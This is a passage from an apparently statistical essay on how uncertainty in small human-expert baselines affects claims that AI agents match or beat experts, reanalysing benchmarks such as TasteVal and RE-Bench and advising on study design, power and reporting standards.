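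Researchers who use a best-of-*n* reference should therefore state *n* and select agent runs in the same way. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI in chemistry and biology, requires developers to report statistical uncertainty for the human baseline. It also requires a brief justification if they summarise human performance with anything other than the mean or the measure used for the model. A developer who compared the best of three people with the average of three runs would therefore need to explain that choice.

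If people and agents have the same spread, taking the best of three on both sides cancels the advantage of selection on average. If one side's scores vary more, that side gains more. In the *PaperBench* example, people with an SD of 13 points would gain 11 points, compared with 5.5 for o1. Comparing best scores is reasonable if we want to know what each can achieve in a few tries, but it doesn't show which is better on average.

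Using the same number of attempts also matters because agent runs are usually much cheaper than human attempts. Kwa and colleagues report that more than 80% of the successful runs in METR's 2025 study cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have cost for the same task. A developer could easily make 50 runs and report the best, which we would expect to score 2.25 SDs above the agent's average. If that run beat the best of three people, the agent might be good value, provided that someone can tell which run is best without seeing the official grades. The result would not show that a typical run is as good as an expert's work.

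### Pass marks

To calculate a time horizon, METR has to score every agent run as a success or a failure. For HCAST tasks, Kwa and colleagues used the target score that the human baseliners were trying to reach. The *RE-Bench* tasks had no target score, so METR set each task's pass mark at the average score of the human runs that lasted seven to nine hours.

If the pass mark is the human average and expert scores are roughly symmetric, about half of experts fail, so an agent that performs exactly like an expert should pass about half the time. In METR's 2025 results, OpenAI's o3 passed 40% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 4%. If the mark were instead the best of three human scores, a new expert would pass 25% of the time.

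A pass mark set from a few experts has its own sampling error. Suppose an agent's average score on a task equals the true expert average, and its scores are normally distributed with the same SD as the experts' scores. Its true pass rate is then 50%. A mark based on four experts has a standard error of half an SD (1/√4). If the four experts happen to be strong and the mark is too high by that amount, the agent must score at least half an SD above its own average to pass, which happens 31% of the time. If the mark is too low by the same amount, the agent passes 69% of the time.

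| Experts behind the mark | Measured pass rate if the mark is off by one standard error | If it is off by two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% or 76% | 8% or 92% |
| 4 | 31% or 69% | 16% or 84% |
| 10 | 38% or 62% | 26% or 74% |
| 25 | 42% or 58% | 34% or 66% |

More agent runs would not correct these errors.

The problem is worse when the agent is more consistent than the experts. Suppose the experts have an SD of 0.20, the agent has an SD of 0.05, and three experts set the mark. The mark's standard error is 0.115, or 2.3 of the agent's SDs. If the mark is off by one standard error, an agent whose true pass rate is 50% will appear to pass either 1% or 99% of the time. Eight runs would probably all succeed or all fail, so the result would look very clear.

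Averaging over tasks reduces the error, because marks that are too high partly offset marks that are too low. For an agent with a true pass rate of 50% on each of the seven *RE-Bench* tasks, setting marks from four experts per task would add a standard error of about 7 percentage points to its average pass rate. With ten experts per task, it would add 4.5 points. *RE-Bench* has about ten human attempts per task, but only those that lasted seven to nine hours counted towards the mark. METR's bootstrap captures some of this error because it resamples whole tasks, as the previous section explains.

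It can't capture a bias that affects all the marks. The *RE-Bench* baseliners had access to AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues say may have raised their scores. If so, all the marks are too high for a comparison with unaided experts, and agents pass less often than they should.

Turning scores into passes and failures also discards information. A run that falls just short of the mark counts the same as one that achieves nothing. Kwa and colleagues tried using the continuous scores instead. They think this extracts more information from the *RE-Bench* tasks but overstates the horizons of recent models, because averaging 0.5 on most tasks is easier than matching human performance half the time. A simpler way to judge whether an agent matches experts on a task is to report the difference between their average scores. An error of 0.05 in the human average then changes the agent's lead by 0.05,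 however consistent the agent is.

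## Do claims that AI matches or beats experts hold once human uncertainty is counted?

*TasteVal* (October 2026) is useful to reanalyse because people and models worked under similar conditions and every model's result has a 95% interval. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that Opus 5.5 significantly outperforms their human reference. The evidence that Opus 5.5 would beat a typical expert is much stronger than the evidence that it would beat the best experts.

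### The compute multiplier

*TasteVal* uses the best expert attempt at each task as its human reference. For each agent run, Jaffe and Sherburn calculated a compute multiplier, which is the computing time the experts needed to reach a given score divided by the computing time the model needed. A multiplier of 2 means the model needed half the computing time.

A person and a model rarely finish with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of the two final scores. It assumes the weaker side needed its full 40 hours to reach that score, and counts only the hours the stronger side took to first reach it. If a model passes the experts' final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20, or 2. OpenAI's o1 finished far below the experts, and its multiplier of 0.07 implies that they needed about 2.8 of their 40 hours to reach its final score. Averages over runs and tasks are geometric means.

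The table gives the results for six of the 20 models, each at its highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75 to 3.70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77 to 3.02 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45 to 1.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.47 | 0.24 to 1.11 |

Opus 5.5 is the only model whose whole interval lies above 1. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also have estimates above 1, but their intervals include it, so even the published figures don't show that either model beat the human reference. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight tasks, so their results come from the other seven. This made little difference, since the two models' multipliers were 2.25 and 1.68 when Jaffe and Sherburn scored everyone on the same seven tasks.

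The lead looks smaller in final scores. On a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1, Opus 5.5 averaged 1.14 (interval 1.01 to 1.31). Jaffe and Sherburn call this score the performance multiplier. A modest lead in score can correspond to a large lead in compute because improvements usually get harder to find as a run goes on.

We can also use the two measures to estimate how sensitive the compute multiplier is to the experts' scores. Between GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rises by 36% (from 0.84 to 1.14), while the compute multiplier rises almost fivefold. Near the human level, each 1% increase in final score therefore corresponds to a roughly 5% increase in the compute multiplier. If the same relation holds for people, replacing the best expert with one who scores 5% higher would cut a model's compute multiplier by about a fifth.

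### What the interval includes

Jaffe and Sherburn held the human results fixed but resampled whole tasks, so their interval still includes chance variation in the human results that is independent from task to task. Each expert attempted only one task, so no one person's skill affected the results on several tasks.

We can estimate how much the multiplier varied between tasks from the published interval. On a natural-log scale, Opus 5.5's interval implies a standard error of about 0.34. With seven tasks, this means the log multipliers of single tasks have a standard deviation of 0.9 to 1.0, so a typical task's multiplier is about 2.6 times higher or lower than the average.

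Some of that variation comes from real differences between tasks and some from the experts. Luck in the best of three attempts accounts for about 15% of the variance between tasks if the log of the compute that experts need has an SD of 0.5, and about 60% if the SD is 1.0. The interval includes this contribution in either case.

With only seven tasks, however, the interval is probably too narrow. A t-interval for seven results uses a multiplier of 2.45 instead of 1.96. That would lower the bottom of Opus 5.5's interval from 1.15 to about 1.00, or to about 0.94 after correcting for the bootstrap's tendency to understate uncertainty in small samples. By these approximate figures, the result is borderline statistically significant if the claim is meant to cover other research tasks of the same kind.

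A claim about only these seven tasks is easier to support, because the real differences between tasks no longer count as error. Earlier studies of programmers suggest expert spreads of 0.5 and 0.7 on the log scale. With those spreads, human error alone gives intervals of about 1.7 to 3.0 and 1.6 to 3.4, respectively. Noise in the agent's runs would widen them somewhat. On these tasks, Opus 5.5 very probably needs less compute than the best of three such experts typically would.

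No version of the interval accounts for an error that affects the whole recruited group. If some feature of the study made all the experts need 15% more compute, correcting for it would lower the bottom of the published interval to 1. To lower the central estimate to 1, the feature would have to multiply the compute they needed by 2.3.

The experts may have been somewhat handicapped, because they did their paid reading after seeing only a high-level summary of the problem and couldn't use AI to design experiments, as many researchers now would. But they don't seem to have been careless or short of time. No human attempt reached the 120-hour limit, and the experts behind the reference proposed an average of 49 experiments each, about twice as many as Opus 5.5 did per run. All 24 experts also asked questions of an AI assistant that reported on the progress of their experiments, with a median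 of 28 questions each. A group-wide handicap of 15% is plausible, but a factor of 2.3 would need a specific explanation.

### What would happen with eight experts per task?

The published interval also doesn't show how the reference would change if more people had tried each task. The best of eight experts is usually better than the best of three, by about 0.58 SDs if the logs of their compute needs are normally distributed. The table shows how Opus 5.5's multiplier would change depending on how much experts differ. It assumes each task had exactly three experts and keeps the relative width of the published interval, although the best of eight would be slightly less noisy.

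| SD of experts' log compute | Equivalent factor | Estimate with eight experts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 1.27 | 2.00 | 1.00 to 3.80 |
| 0.50 | 1.6 | 1.72 | 0.86 to 3.27 |
| 0.70 | 2.0 | 1.54 | 0.77 to 2.92 |
| 1.00 | 2.7 | 1.29 | 0.65 to 2.45 |
| 1.44 | 4.2 | 1.00 | 0.50 to 1.90 |

An SD of 0.24, about half of what is typical for programmers' working times, is enough to bring the lower limit to 1. If compute varies five times as much as final scores, an SD of only 5% in experts' scores would produce this spread. Jaffe and Sherburn report a large variance in human performance, so the true SD is probably higher. Opus 5.5's lead would therefore probably not have been statistically significant with eight experts per task.

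It's much less likely that the lead would have disappeared. That would take an SD of 1.44 among experts, with a typical expert needing either four times as much compute as the median or a quarter as much. With that much spread, luck in the best of three attempts would by itself make the tasks' log multipliers vary with an SD of 1.08. Their actual SD, from all sources together, was between 0.9 and 1.0. With seven tasks, this is evidence against an expert SD of 1.44 but doesn't rule it out.

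A best-of-eight reference suits readers interested in top experts. Readers interested in typical experts would need to adjust the multiplier in the other direction. The best of three is about 0.85 SDs better than the average, so with an SD of 0.5, Opus 5.5's multiplier against an average expert would be about 3.5, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.7. Even with the wider t-interval, the lower limit would be at least 1.4.

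On the same assumption, Fable 5.1's multiplier would be 2.6 (1.1 to 5.6) and GPT-6 Astra's would be 2.4 (1.2 to 4.6). Both intervals now exclude 1, although Fable 5.1's would include it again with the t-interval. So the human sample gives fairly good evidence that Opus 5.5 is more efficient than the average expert of the kind recruited, and weaker evidence for the other two. It can't show that any of these models is more efficient than the best people in the field.

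### How much does beating every expert on one task show?

These adjustments assume a particular spread and a normal distribution. For a single task, we need neither assumption if we ask only how many experts the agent beat.

Suppose a fraction *p* of all suitable experts would score below the agent, and we know the agent's level accurately from many runs. If a study recruits *n* experts at random, the chance that all of them score below the agent is *p*ⁿ. An agent exactly at the experts' median would beat all three experts in a three-person study 12.5% of the time, which is too often to conclude from such a result that an agent is better than the median expert.

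To find the lowest percentile that the result leaves open at 95% confidence, we set the chance to 5%:

*p*ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

Beating both experts in a two-expert comparison shows only that an agent is above the 22nd percentile of experts.

The formula is associated with the statistician Samuel Wilks and is common in nuclear safety, where measurements are also scarce. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (Blatman, Delage and colleagues, 2017) uses it to relate the number of measurements to the share of the population below the highest one. *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (2026) gives a more general version, based on the beta distribution, which also covers an agent that loses to one or more of the experts.

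| Experts | Percentile exceeded if the agent beats all of them | If it beats all but one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22nd | 3rd |
| 3 | 37th | 14th |
| 5 | 55th | 34th |
| 10 | 74th | 61st |
| 29 | 90th | 85th |

Even if an agent beats every expert in a comparison, it takes 5 experts to show that it is above the median and 29 to show that it is above the 90th percentile. If one expert beats the agent, those numbers rise to 8 and 46.

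Losing to a few experts is equally weak evidence that an agent is worse than experts in general. Srivastava and colleagues had two experts per task in *AppSci-Bench*, and losing to both shows only that an agent is below the 78th percentile.

Several tasks together can show more than one task alone. If an agent were at the same percentile on all eight *TasteVal* tasks and beat all 24 experts, it would have to be above the 88th percentile. But an agent's percentile probably varies by task, and beating three people at one task doesn't tell us much about how the agent would do at another.

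*Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) criticises Wilks's method as too conservative in small and moderate samples because it uses only whole numbers of observations. For the median, four experts give 94% confidence, just short of the target, and five give 97%. In comparisons with experts, though, a bigger weakness is that the method ignores the size of the lead. An agent that narrowly beats three experts gets the same percentile as one that scores twice as high as any of them.

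Using the size of an AI's lead requires an assumption about how scores vary, and the result can depend heavily on that assumption. On Leelawat and Griffin's detective puzzles, GPT-5 outscored all five students. If we count only wins, the 95% lower limit on GPT-5's rank among such students is the 55th percentile. If we assume normally distributed scores and allow for uncertainty in their mean and SD, the limit rises to about the 70th percentile. Leelawat and Griffin's own bootstrap gave the 86th.

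The first two limits are calculated as if GPT-5's score were exact, so accounting for uncertainty from the choice of puzzles would lower them further. The 15-point difference between them comes from the normality assumption, which five scores are too few to check. Blatman and colleagues warn about this problem in their own field, especially when the extreme end of the distribution matters most. Of the three limits, the 70th percentile seems the most reasonable for scores averaged over many questions, and it is far below the published estimate of the 98th.

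Random recruitment is also an assumption, and calculation cannot guarantee it. Suppose that experts in the top half of the field are half as likely to accept the job as those in the bottom half. An agent at the field's median would then score higher than two thirds of the people who accept. It would beat three out of three experts about 30% of the time, compared with 12.5% under random recruitment, and a study would need eight experts instead of five to show that an agent is above the median.

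### Beating experts and matching them

A researcher needs an interval that lies entirely above 1 to claim that an agent beats the human reference. Researchers often claim that an agent matches experts on much weaker evidence, namely that a study found no statistically significant difference between them. A small enough study will nearly always produce that result.

By that standard, GPT-5.5 matches the experts in *TasteVal*, because its interval (0.24 to 1.11) includes 1. But its estimate implies that it needed about twice as much compute as they did, and the low end of the interval implies about four times as much. With fewer tasks or experts, the intervals would be wider and more models would appear to match the experts.

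Claiming that an agent matches experts requires a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall that still counts as a match. The researcher sets the margin in advance and then checks whether the entire interval lies above it. For example, if a match allows the agent up to 50% more compute, the lower limit of its multiplier has to be above 1/1.5, or 0.67. The table applies three margins to the published intervals. It also includes Opus 5.0 at a medium reasoning setting, whose estimate of 0.97 is closer to 1 than any other model's.

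| Model | Lower limit | Up to 25% more compute | Up to 50% more | Up to twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 1.15 | Match | Match | Match |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.77 | Not shown | Match | Match |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.75 | Not shown | Match | Match |
| Opus 5.0 | 0.69 | Not shown | Match | Match |
| Opus 5.0 (medium) | 0.58 | Not shown | Not shown | Match |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.45 | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
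| GPT-5.5 | 0.24 | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

Opus 5.0 at the medium setting has almost exactly the same estimate as the experts but passes only the loosest test. Its interval runs from 0.58 to 1.81, so it could need 70% more compute than the experts or just over half as much. The result also depends on the margin for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Developers have to set the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they could pick the one that gives the answer they prefer.

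The margin also has to be defined against a specific human reference. Opus 4.8 fails all three tests against the best of about three experts. If experts' log compute has an SD of 0.5, Opus 4.8's lower limit against an average expert would be about 0.69, enough to pass the 50% test. The claim that Opus 4.8 matches experts could therefore be reasonable for average experts but unsupported for the best of a small group.

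Jaffe and Sherburn interpret a non-significant result carefully in one of their experiments. They hid the scoring function on four of the tasks, as might happen in real research, which often lacks a clean measure of progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell to 49% of its normal value, with an interval of 19% to 104%. They say that withholding the function roughly halves the multiplier, although the fall isn't significant with only four tasks. The lack of significance doesn't show that the scoring function makes no difference.

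*HugAgent* (2025), which tests how well models simulate the reasoning of individual people, limits its claims in a similar way. Its human ceiling comes from 13 people who retook the test after 14 days. On predicting how someone's beliefs will change, the highest upper limit for any model was 72.7, below the human lower limit of 80.9, so the paper reports a gap. On inferring what someone currently believes, the models' upper limits were below the human estimate but inside the human interval, and the paper doesn't claim a gap. That is sensible, but two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is statistically significant, so an interval for the difference itself would settle whether there is a gap.

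### Does an error in the reference affect rankings and trends?

Many readers of *TasteVal* will care more about how fast models are improving than about whether Opus 5.5 has passed the experts. A poor human reference may hardly matter for measuring improvement. If the experts were twice as slow as they should have been, every model's multiplier would be twice as high as it should be, but the models would stay in the same order, and a multiplier that doubles every three months would still do so.

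In logarithms, the error adds the same constant to every model, so it cancels when we subtract one model's result from another's. It does change the date at which the trend reaches human level:

shift in the date of parity = log₂(error factor) × doubling time

Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. At that rate, a twofold error in the reference moves the date of parity by only three months. Moving from three experts to eight, with a log SD of 0.5, would move it by about five weeks. This is a strong reason not to dismiss the whole study for having only three experts per task. Jaffe and Sherburn also say they are more confident in the trend than in any one model's multiplier.

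One of their side experiments shows how much error can cancel when two AI results are compared. They tested Opus 4.8 in the normal setup, where a separate agent writes the code, and in one where it did everything itself. Its multipliers were 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) and 0.80 (0.38 to 1.80), respectively, and the ratio between them was 1.05 (0.69 to 1.67). If the two results had been independent, the ratio's interval would have been more than twice as wide on a log scale. It was narrower because both setups used the same tasks and human reference, so much of the uncertainty was common to both and cancelled in the ratio.

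The reply also applies to forecasts that use only the growth rate. Jaffe and Sherburn put their rate into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how quickly AI will speed up its own development. This moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. A constant error in the human reference wouldn't affect this forecast, because it wouldn't change the growth rate. There are many other reasons to doubt the forecast, which they describe as a naive extrapolation.

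The parity date is about as sensitive to errors in the experts' final scores as to equivalent errors in compute. If the best experts should have finished 10% higher, parity moves by about two months on the performance measure. The same 10% corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 in compute, which also moves parity by about two months. Because the performance multiplier doubles only every 14.6 months, a twofold error in final scores would move parity by more than a year, but that is a far larger error than a twofold error in compute.

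The reply doesn't help with a claim about the present. If a company is deciding whether its current model has reached expert level, a twofold error in the reference can change the answer, and knowing the growth rate doesn't correct that error. The reply also doesn't help much when progress is slow. Before December 2025, the compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months, and at that rate the same error would shift the date of parity by 14 months.

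It also fails if the error differs between models, which can happen even when the experts stay the same. The calculation compares o1 with the experts' results after about three hours, and a model near human level with their results after 40 hours. If the recruited experts started quickly but improved less later on than other experts would have, older models would look too weak and recent ones too strong, and the trend would look steeper than it is.

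The multiplier rose from 0.28 for GPT-5.2 to 2.30 for Opus 5.5, or about three doublings in nine months at the published doubling time of 3.0 months. If better experts would have halved Opus 5.5's multiplier without affecting GPT-5.2's, there would have been about two doublings, and the doubling time would be roughly 4.5 months.

*TasteVal*'s method partly guards against this. Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Opus 5.0 instead of directly with people, then use a conversion ratio for each task to express the result in human terms. An error in that ratio affects all the newest models equally, so it does not change their ranking. But the method assumes that the ratio is the same at every score, and older models' results depend on different comparisons.

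Jaffe and Sherburn also recalculated the doubling time in many ways, such as leaving out the two newest models or changing how the references connect, and the median was always between 2.5 and 3.0 months. These results are reassuring about the method, but all the checks they describe use the same experts. They acknowledge that experts with a different level of skill could change both the multipliers and the doubling time.

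Rankings can be wrong when models attempt different tasks. If the experts on one task happened to be weak, the scores relative to experts rise for every model that attempted it, but not for a model that refused it. The check on seven common tasks suggests this made little difference for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

The error will also change if a later edition of a benchmark recruits new experts. Suppose models become twice as efficient in three months, but the new edition has eight experts per task instead of three, with a log SD of 0.5. The measured multiplier would rise by a factor of only 1.5. Someone comparing the two editions would think progress had slowed, unless the researchers had also scored an older model against the new group.

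## How should a study spend its money on experts, and what should it report?

A researcher with a fixed budget can either pay more experts to attempt each task or build more tasks. If the claim is about an agent's average lead on a certain kind of task, building more tasks is often better, even if that leaves only one expert per task.

### More experts or more tasks?

Suppose that adding a task costs *c*ₜ and each human attempt costs *c*ₕ. A study with *T* tasks and *n* experts per task then costs *T*(*c*ₜ + *n**c*ₕ). By the formula derived earlier, the variance of the agent's average lead over the experts' mean is

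(*A*² + *σ*ₕ²/*n*) ÷ *T*

Here *σ*ₕ is the expert spread. *A* is the standard deviation (SD) of everything else that makes the measured lead vary from task to task, which includes real differences between tasks and luck in the agent's runs. A budget *B* pays for *B*/(*c*ₜ + *n**c*ₕ) tasks, so the variance becomes

(*A*² + *σ*ₕ²/*n*)(*c*ₜ + *n**c*ₕ) ÷ *B*

Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms, and only two of them depend on *n*. One, *A*²*c*ₕ*n*, grows as experts are added, and the other, *σ*ₕ²*c*ₜ/*n*, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best number of experts per task is

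*n* = (*σ*ₕ/*A*) × √(*c*ₜ/*c*ₕ)

The budget has dropped out, so a richer study should buy more tasks and keep the same number of experts on each.

Jaffe and Sherburn report that a human attempt in *TasteVal* cost $9,123 on average, including salary at $119 an hour. They estimate that designing and implementing a task took 30 hours, which would cost $3,570 at the same wage. With equal SDs, the best number of experts per task is then √(3,570/9,123), or 0.63. A task needs at least one expert to have a human score, so the study should use one per task and spend the rest of the money on more tasks.

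The table compares four ways to spend roughly what *TasteVal*'s 24 human attempts and eight tasks would have cost at these prices. It uses the SDs from the earlier example: 0.20 between experts, 0.15 for the agent's true leads across tasks and 0.15 between agent runs, with six runs per task. The last column gives the smallest true lead that each design would have an 80% chance of detecting, as explained later in this section.

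| Design | Human attempts | Cost without agent runs | Standard error of the average lead | Smallest detectable lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tasks, 3 experts each | 24 | $248,000 | 0.070 | 0.23 |
| 11 tasks, 2 experts each | 22 | $240,000 | 0.065 | 0.20 |
| 15 tasks, 6 of them with 2 experts | 21 | $245,000 | 0.062 | 0.19 |
| 19 tasks, 1 expert each | 19 | $241,000 | 0.059 | 0.17 |

The assumed cost of a task could be much too low without changing the answer. If the SDs are equal, a second expert per task is worthwhile only when a task costs more than twice as much as a human attempt, or about 153 hours of work at this wage. The assumed 30 hours may well leave out some of the checking that each task went through, but probably not 120 hours of it.

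The cost of agent runs affects the best number of experts more when a study tests many models. Six runs of Opus 5.5, at $282 each, add $1,692 to the cost of a task and raise the square root only to 0.76. Six runs for each of 20 models at that price would add almost $34,000 per task, and the best number of experts would be two.

The SDs are harder to estimate than the costs. In *TasteVal*, the logs of single-task compute multipliers seem to have an SD of 0.9 to 1.0, as estimated in the previous section. After subtracting the experts' contribution, the formula gives 0.4 experts per task if the log SD among experts is 0.5, and 1.1 if it is 1.0. One expert per task is the best whole number in both cases. Jaffe and Sherburn note that multipliers often differ between tasks by orders of magnitude, and that resampling tasks accounts for most of their uncertainty.

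The formula assumes that the human reference is a mean. A best-of-three reference needs three attempts on every task, which adds to the cost of the study.

### When one expert per task isn't enough

One expert per task can support a claim about similar tasks in general, but a claim about these particular tasks needs a second expert on at least some of them. The third design in the table is a reasonable compromise. Its six tasks with two experts give six independent pieces of information about how much experts differ, enough to put the true SD between about 0.6 and 2.2 times the estimate. That range is rough but far better than nothing. The researcher should choose the six tasks at random, because giving second experts to the tasks that look most contentious would make the estimated spread too high for the rest.

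Supporting a claim about a single task costs far more. If experts' scores have an SD of 0.20 and the agent's average is known almost exactly, a study with three experts can detect only a gap of about 0.65 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Detecting a gap of 0.20 takes 10 experts, and a gap of 0.10 takes 34. At *TasteVal*'s prices, 34 attempts would cost $310,000, more than all the human attempts in that study combined. Most studies that can afford only a few experts per task should therefore avoid claims such as "the agent beats experts at data selection" and limit their claims to the average across tasks.

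### What could the study detect?

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, examined this problem in research on language processing. The power of a study is the probability that it will find a statistically significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%, and the smallest effect that reaches this level is the minimum detectable effect. For an average lead, it is approximately

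smallest detectable lead ≈ (*t*₀.₉₇₅ + *t*₀.₈₀) × standard error

The two multipliers come from the t-distribution with *T* − 1 degrees of freedom. For eight tasks they are 2.36 and 0.90, so the smallest detectable lead is about 3.3 standard errors, compared with about 3.0 for 19 tasks. Adding tasks therefore lowers the smallest detectable lead both by reducing the standard error and by making the estimate of it more reliable.

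If the agent's true lead were 0.15, the eight-task design would give a significant result about 45% of the time, and the 19-task design about two thirds of the time. A researcher who wants to show that an agent matches experts can use the same calculation. When the two are truly equal, the smallest detectable lead is also the narrowest non-inferiority margin that the study has an 80% chance of meeting.

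Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. In the eight-task design, a lead must be at least about 0.17 to be significant. If the true lead is 0.10, nearly all the significant results will exaggerate it. Card and colleagues point out that publishing only significant results makes the literature misleading.

There is rarely a simple formula for power when a design has shared experts, failed attempts or a best-of-*n* reference, and Card and colleagues recommend simulation for such designs. The researcher assumes a true lead and a value for each SD, generates artificial scores for every task and expert, and runs the planned statistical test on them. After thousands of repetitions, the power is the share of simulated studies with a significant result in the right direction. The simulation takes only minutes and can be run before any experts are paid.

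The assumed SDs will be partly guesswork, so it's best to try several. The pairs of scores in *AppSci-Bench* are consistent with an expert SD from about 0.09 to 0.27. With the central estimate of 0.13, the smallest detectable lead is 0.21 for eight tasks with three experts and 0.14 for 19 tasks with one. With an SD of 0.27, those figures rise to 0.26 and 0.21. The calculation should come before the study. Card and colleagues advise against computing power afterwards from the effect that a single experiment found.

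### Several tasks per person

Giving each person several tasks can save on recruitment and training, and it is the practical way to separate lasting skill from luck, but it means sampling fewer people for the same number of attempts. In the eight-task design with 24 human attempts, if skill accounts for half the variance between experts, the standard error is 0.070 with 24 people doing one task each, 0.076 with 12 people doing two each, and 0.086 with six people doing four each. The loss of precision from assigning two tasks per person seems modest, although doing two tasks as long as *TasteVal*'s would be very demanding for participants.

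Balanced assignments prevent one person from having too much influence. With eight tasks and 12 people, the tasks can be treated as the corners of a cube and the people as its edges. Each person attempts the two tasks at the ends of their edge, so every task has three people and no two people share the same pair of tasks. The researcher should also vary the order so that each task comes first for one or two of its three people. Otherwise, some tasks could be attempted only by people who are still learning the interface.

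Random assignment works only among people who are qualified for the tasks. A specialist in image models may be a poor choice for a problem about multilingual text, and even a perfectly balanced design would not fix that mismatch. In that case, the researcher can divide the tasks by field and randomise within each one.

### Decisions to make before the agents run

The choice of human statistic and the planned analysis need the same protection as the non-inferiority margin. The simplest way to protect all three is to write them in a dated document before looking at any agent scores.

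The plan should also fix the number of experts on each task. Suppose that an agent performs exactly at the experts' average, and that the researchers pay for a second expert only on tasks where the agent beat the first. On those tasks, averaging in the second score tends to halve the human shortfall. On the others, a lucky first score is left uncorrected. The overall human average would then be about 0.2 SDs too high, even though every expert was recruited fairly. Adding a second expert only where the first beat the agent would make it too low by the same amount.

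A study can commit to its plan in advance even if its tasks are secret. *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows developers to register their interpretations of possible results privately with a credible third party. A study could also publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later changed the text.

### People who do tasks and people who judge them

Several recent papers address how many humans an evaluation needs, but most are about raters, who judge outputs, and not people who perform the tasks. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a Google Research post, conclude that the usual one, three or five raters per item are often too few and that more than ten are often necessary. Because this finding is about raters, it does not prove that three experts per task are too few.

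*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) fitted a simulator to datasets in which many people had labelled the same items, for example by marking social media comments as toxic or not. It then simulated two models, one that answered just like the human raters and one with added noise, and checked whether a statistical test could tell them apart. The total number of ratings ranged from 100 to 50,000, with between 1 and 500 raters per item. For every dataset, at least one measure gave reliable results with 1,000 ratings or fewer, and the reliable design with the fewest total ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item.

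In these datasets, disagreement is part of what the researchers want to measure. If 60% of people find a comment toxic, a good model should perhaps reflect that, and three raters can't distinguish 60% from 90%. When experts attempt a research task, however, their differences mostly make the average harder to estimate. Extra items were also free in Pandita and colleagues' budget, which counted only ratings, whereas an extra research task may take a week to build.

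Their method is still useful, and so is their finding that the best design depends on the measure. When they scored models by agreement with the majority label, adding items helped more than adding raters, but when the measure used the full range of opinions, adding raters per item helped more. Similarly, a study of the average lead benefits most from more tasks, while a study of where an agent ranks among experts needs more people on each task. How many more depends on how much experts differ, which we can't learn from data on toxic comments.

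Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, studied comparisons in which people choose the better of two models' answers. If a fraction *p* of judgments favour one model, detecting that preference with 90% power takes about 2.63/(*p* − 0.5)² judgments, or about 731 when *p* is 56%. The same inverse-square rule applies when experts perform tasks, so halving the difference we want to detect roughly quadruples the number of attempts needed. Lee also argues that comparisons are often inconclusive because they use too few judgments.

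Lee's advice to start with a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments doesn't transfer as well, because 30 attempts at a week-long task would already be a large study. Even with raters, a pilot gives an unreliable estimate of the size of the effect. With 50 judgments, an observed preference of 56% has a standard error of 7 points, so the true figure could easily be 50%. A small pilot with experts is more useful for finding faults in the tasks and getting a first idea of how much results vary. The researcher can then plan the study to detect the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

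Some studies need experts to do the work and other experts to grade it. Adding graders doesn't enlarge the sample of experts who do the work, so a report should give the two numbers separately.

### What reporting standards ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)* covers tests of whether AI could help someone misuse chemistry or biology, but most of its rules on human baselines would suit research tasks equally well. For each item, it sets a minimum standard and a higher one for full credit.

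| Topic | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| People | Total number and qualifications, including the specific field of any "experts" | How the developer recruited them, and anything likely to bias the sample |
| Results | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, reasons for the choice of statistic, and differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How participants were motivated, time actually spent, and any problems |

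All of this has to appear in the developer's own report, even if another organisation tested the people. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why. If the reason is money, the developer gets full credit only by giving supporting detail, such as a rough cost estimate.

The standard grades a study's reporting rather than its quality, so it can do only a limited amount about small samples. Its explanatory text recommends using a power calculation to choose the number of participants, but the scored criteria don't require one. A developer could test only two experts, describe them fully, accurately report a very wide interval and still receive full credit for a weak comparison. The criteria also require summary statistics but not individual scores, so readers might not be able to recalculate the interval or replace a best score with a mean.

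Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one report partly or fully met 16 of 23 criteria, and at least one fully met eight. No report met the other seven. (The full standard has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as those for tests with and without a human baseline, which presumably explains the lower total.)

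All three reports included a version of the same virology test, but none gave both human scores and labelled confidence intervals for the model. Google DeepMind's report left out the human scores, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's left out the intervals. Readers needed both to judge whether the model had beaten the experts.

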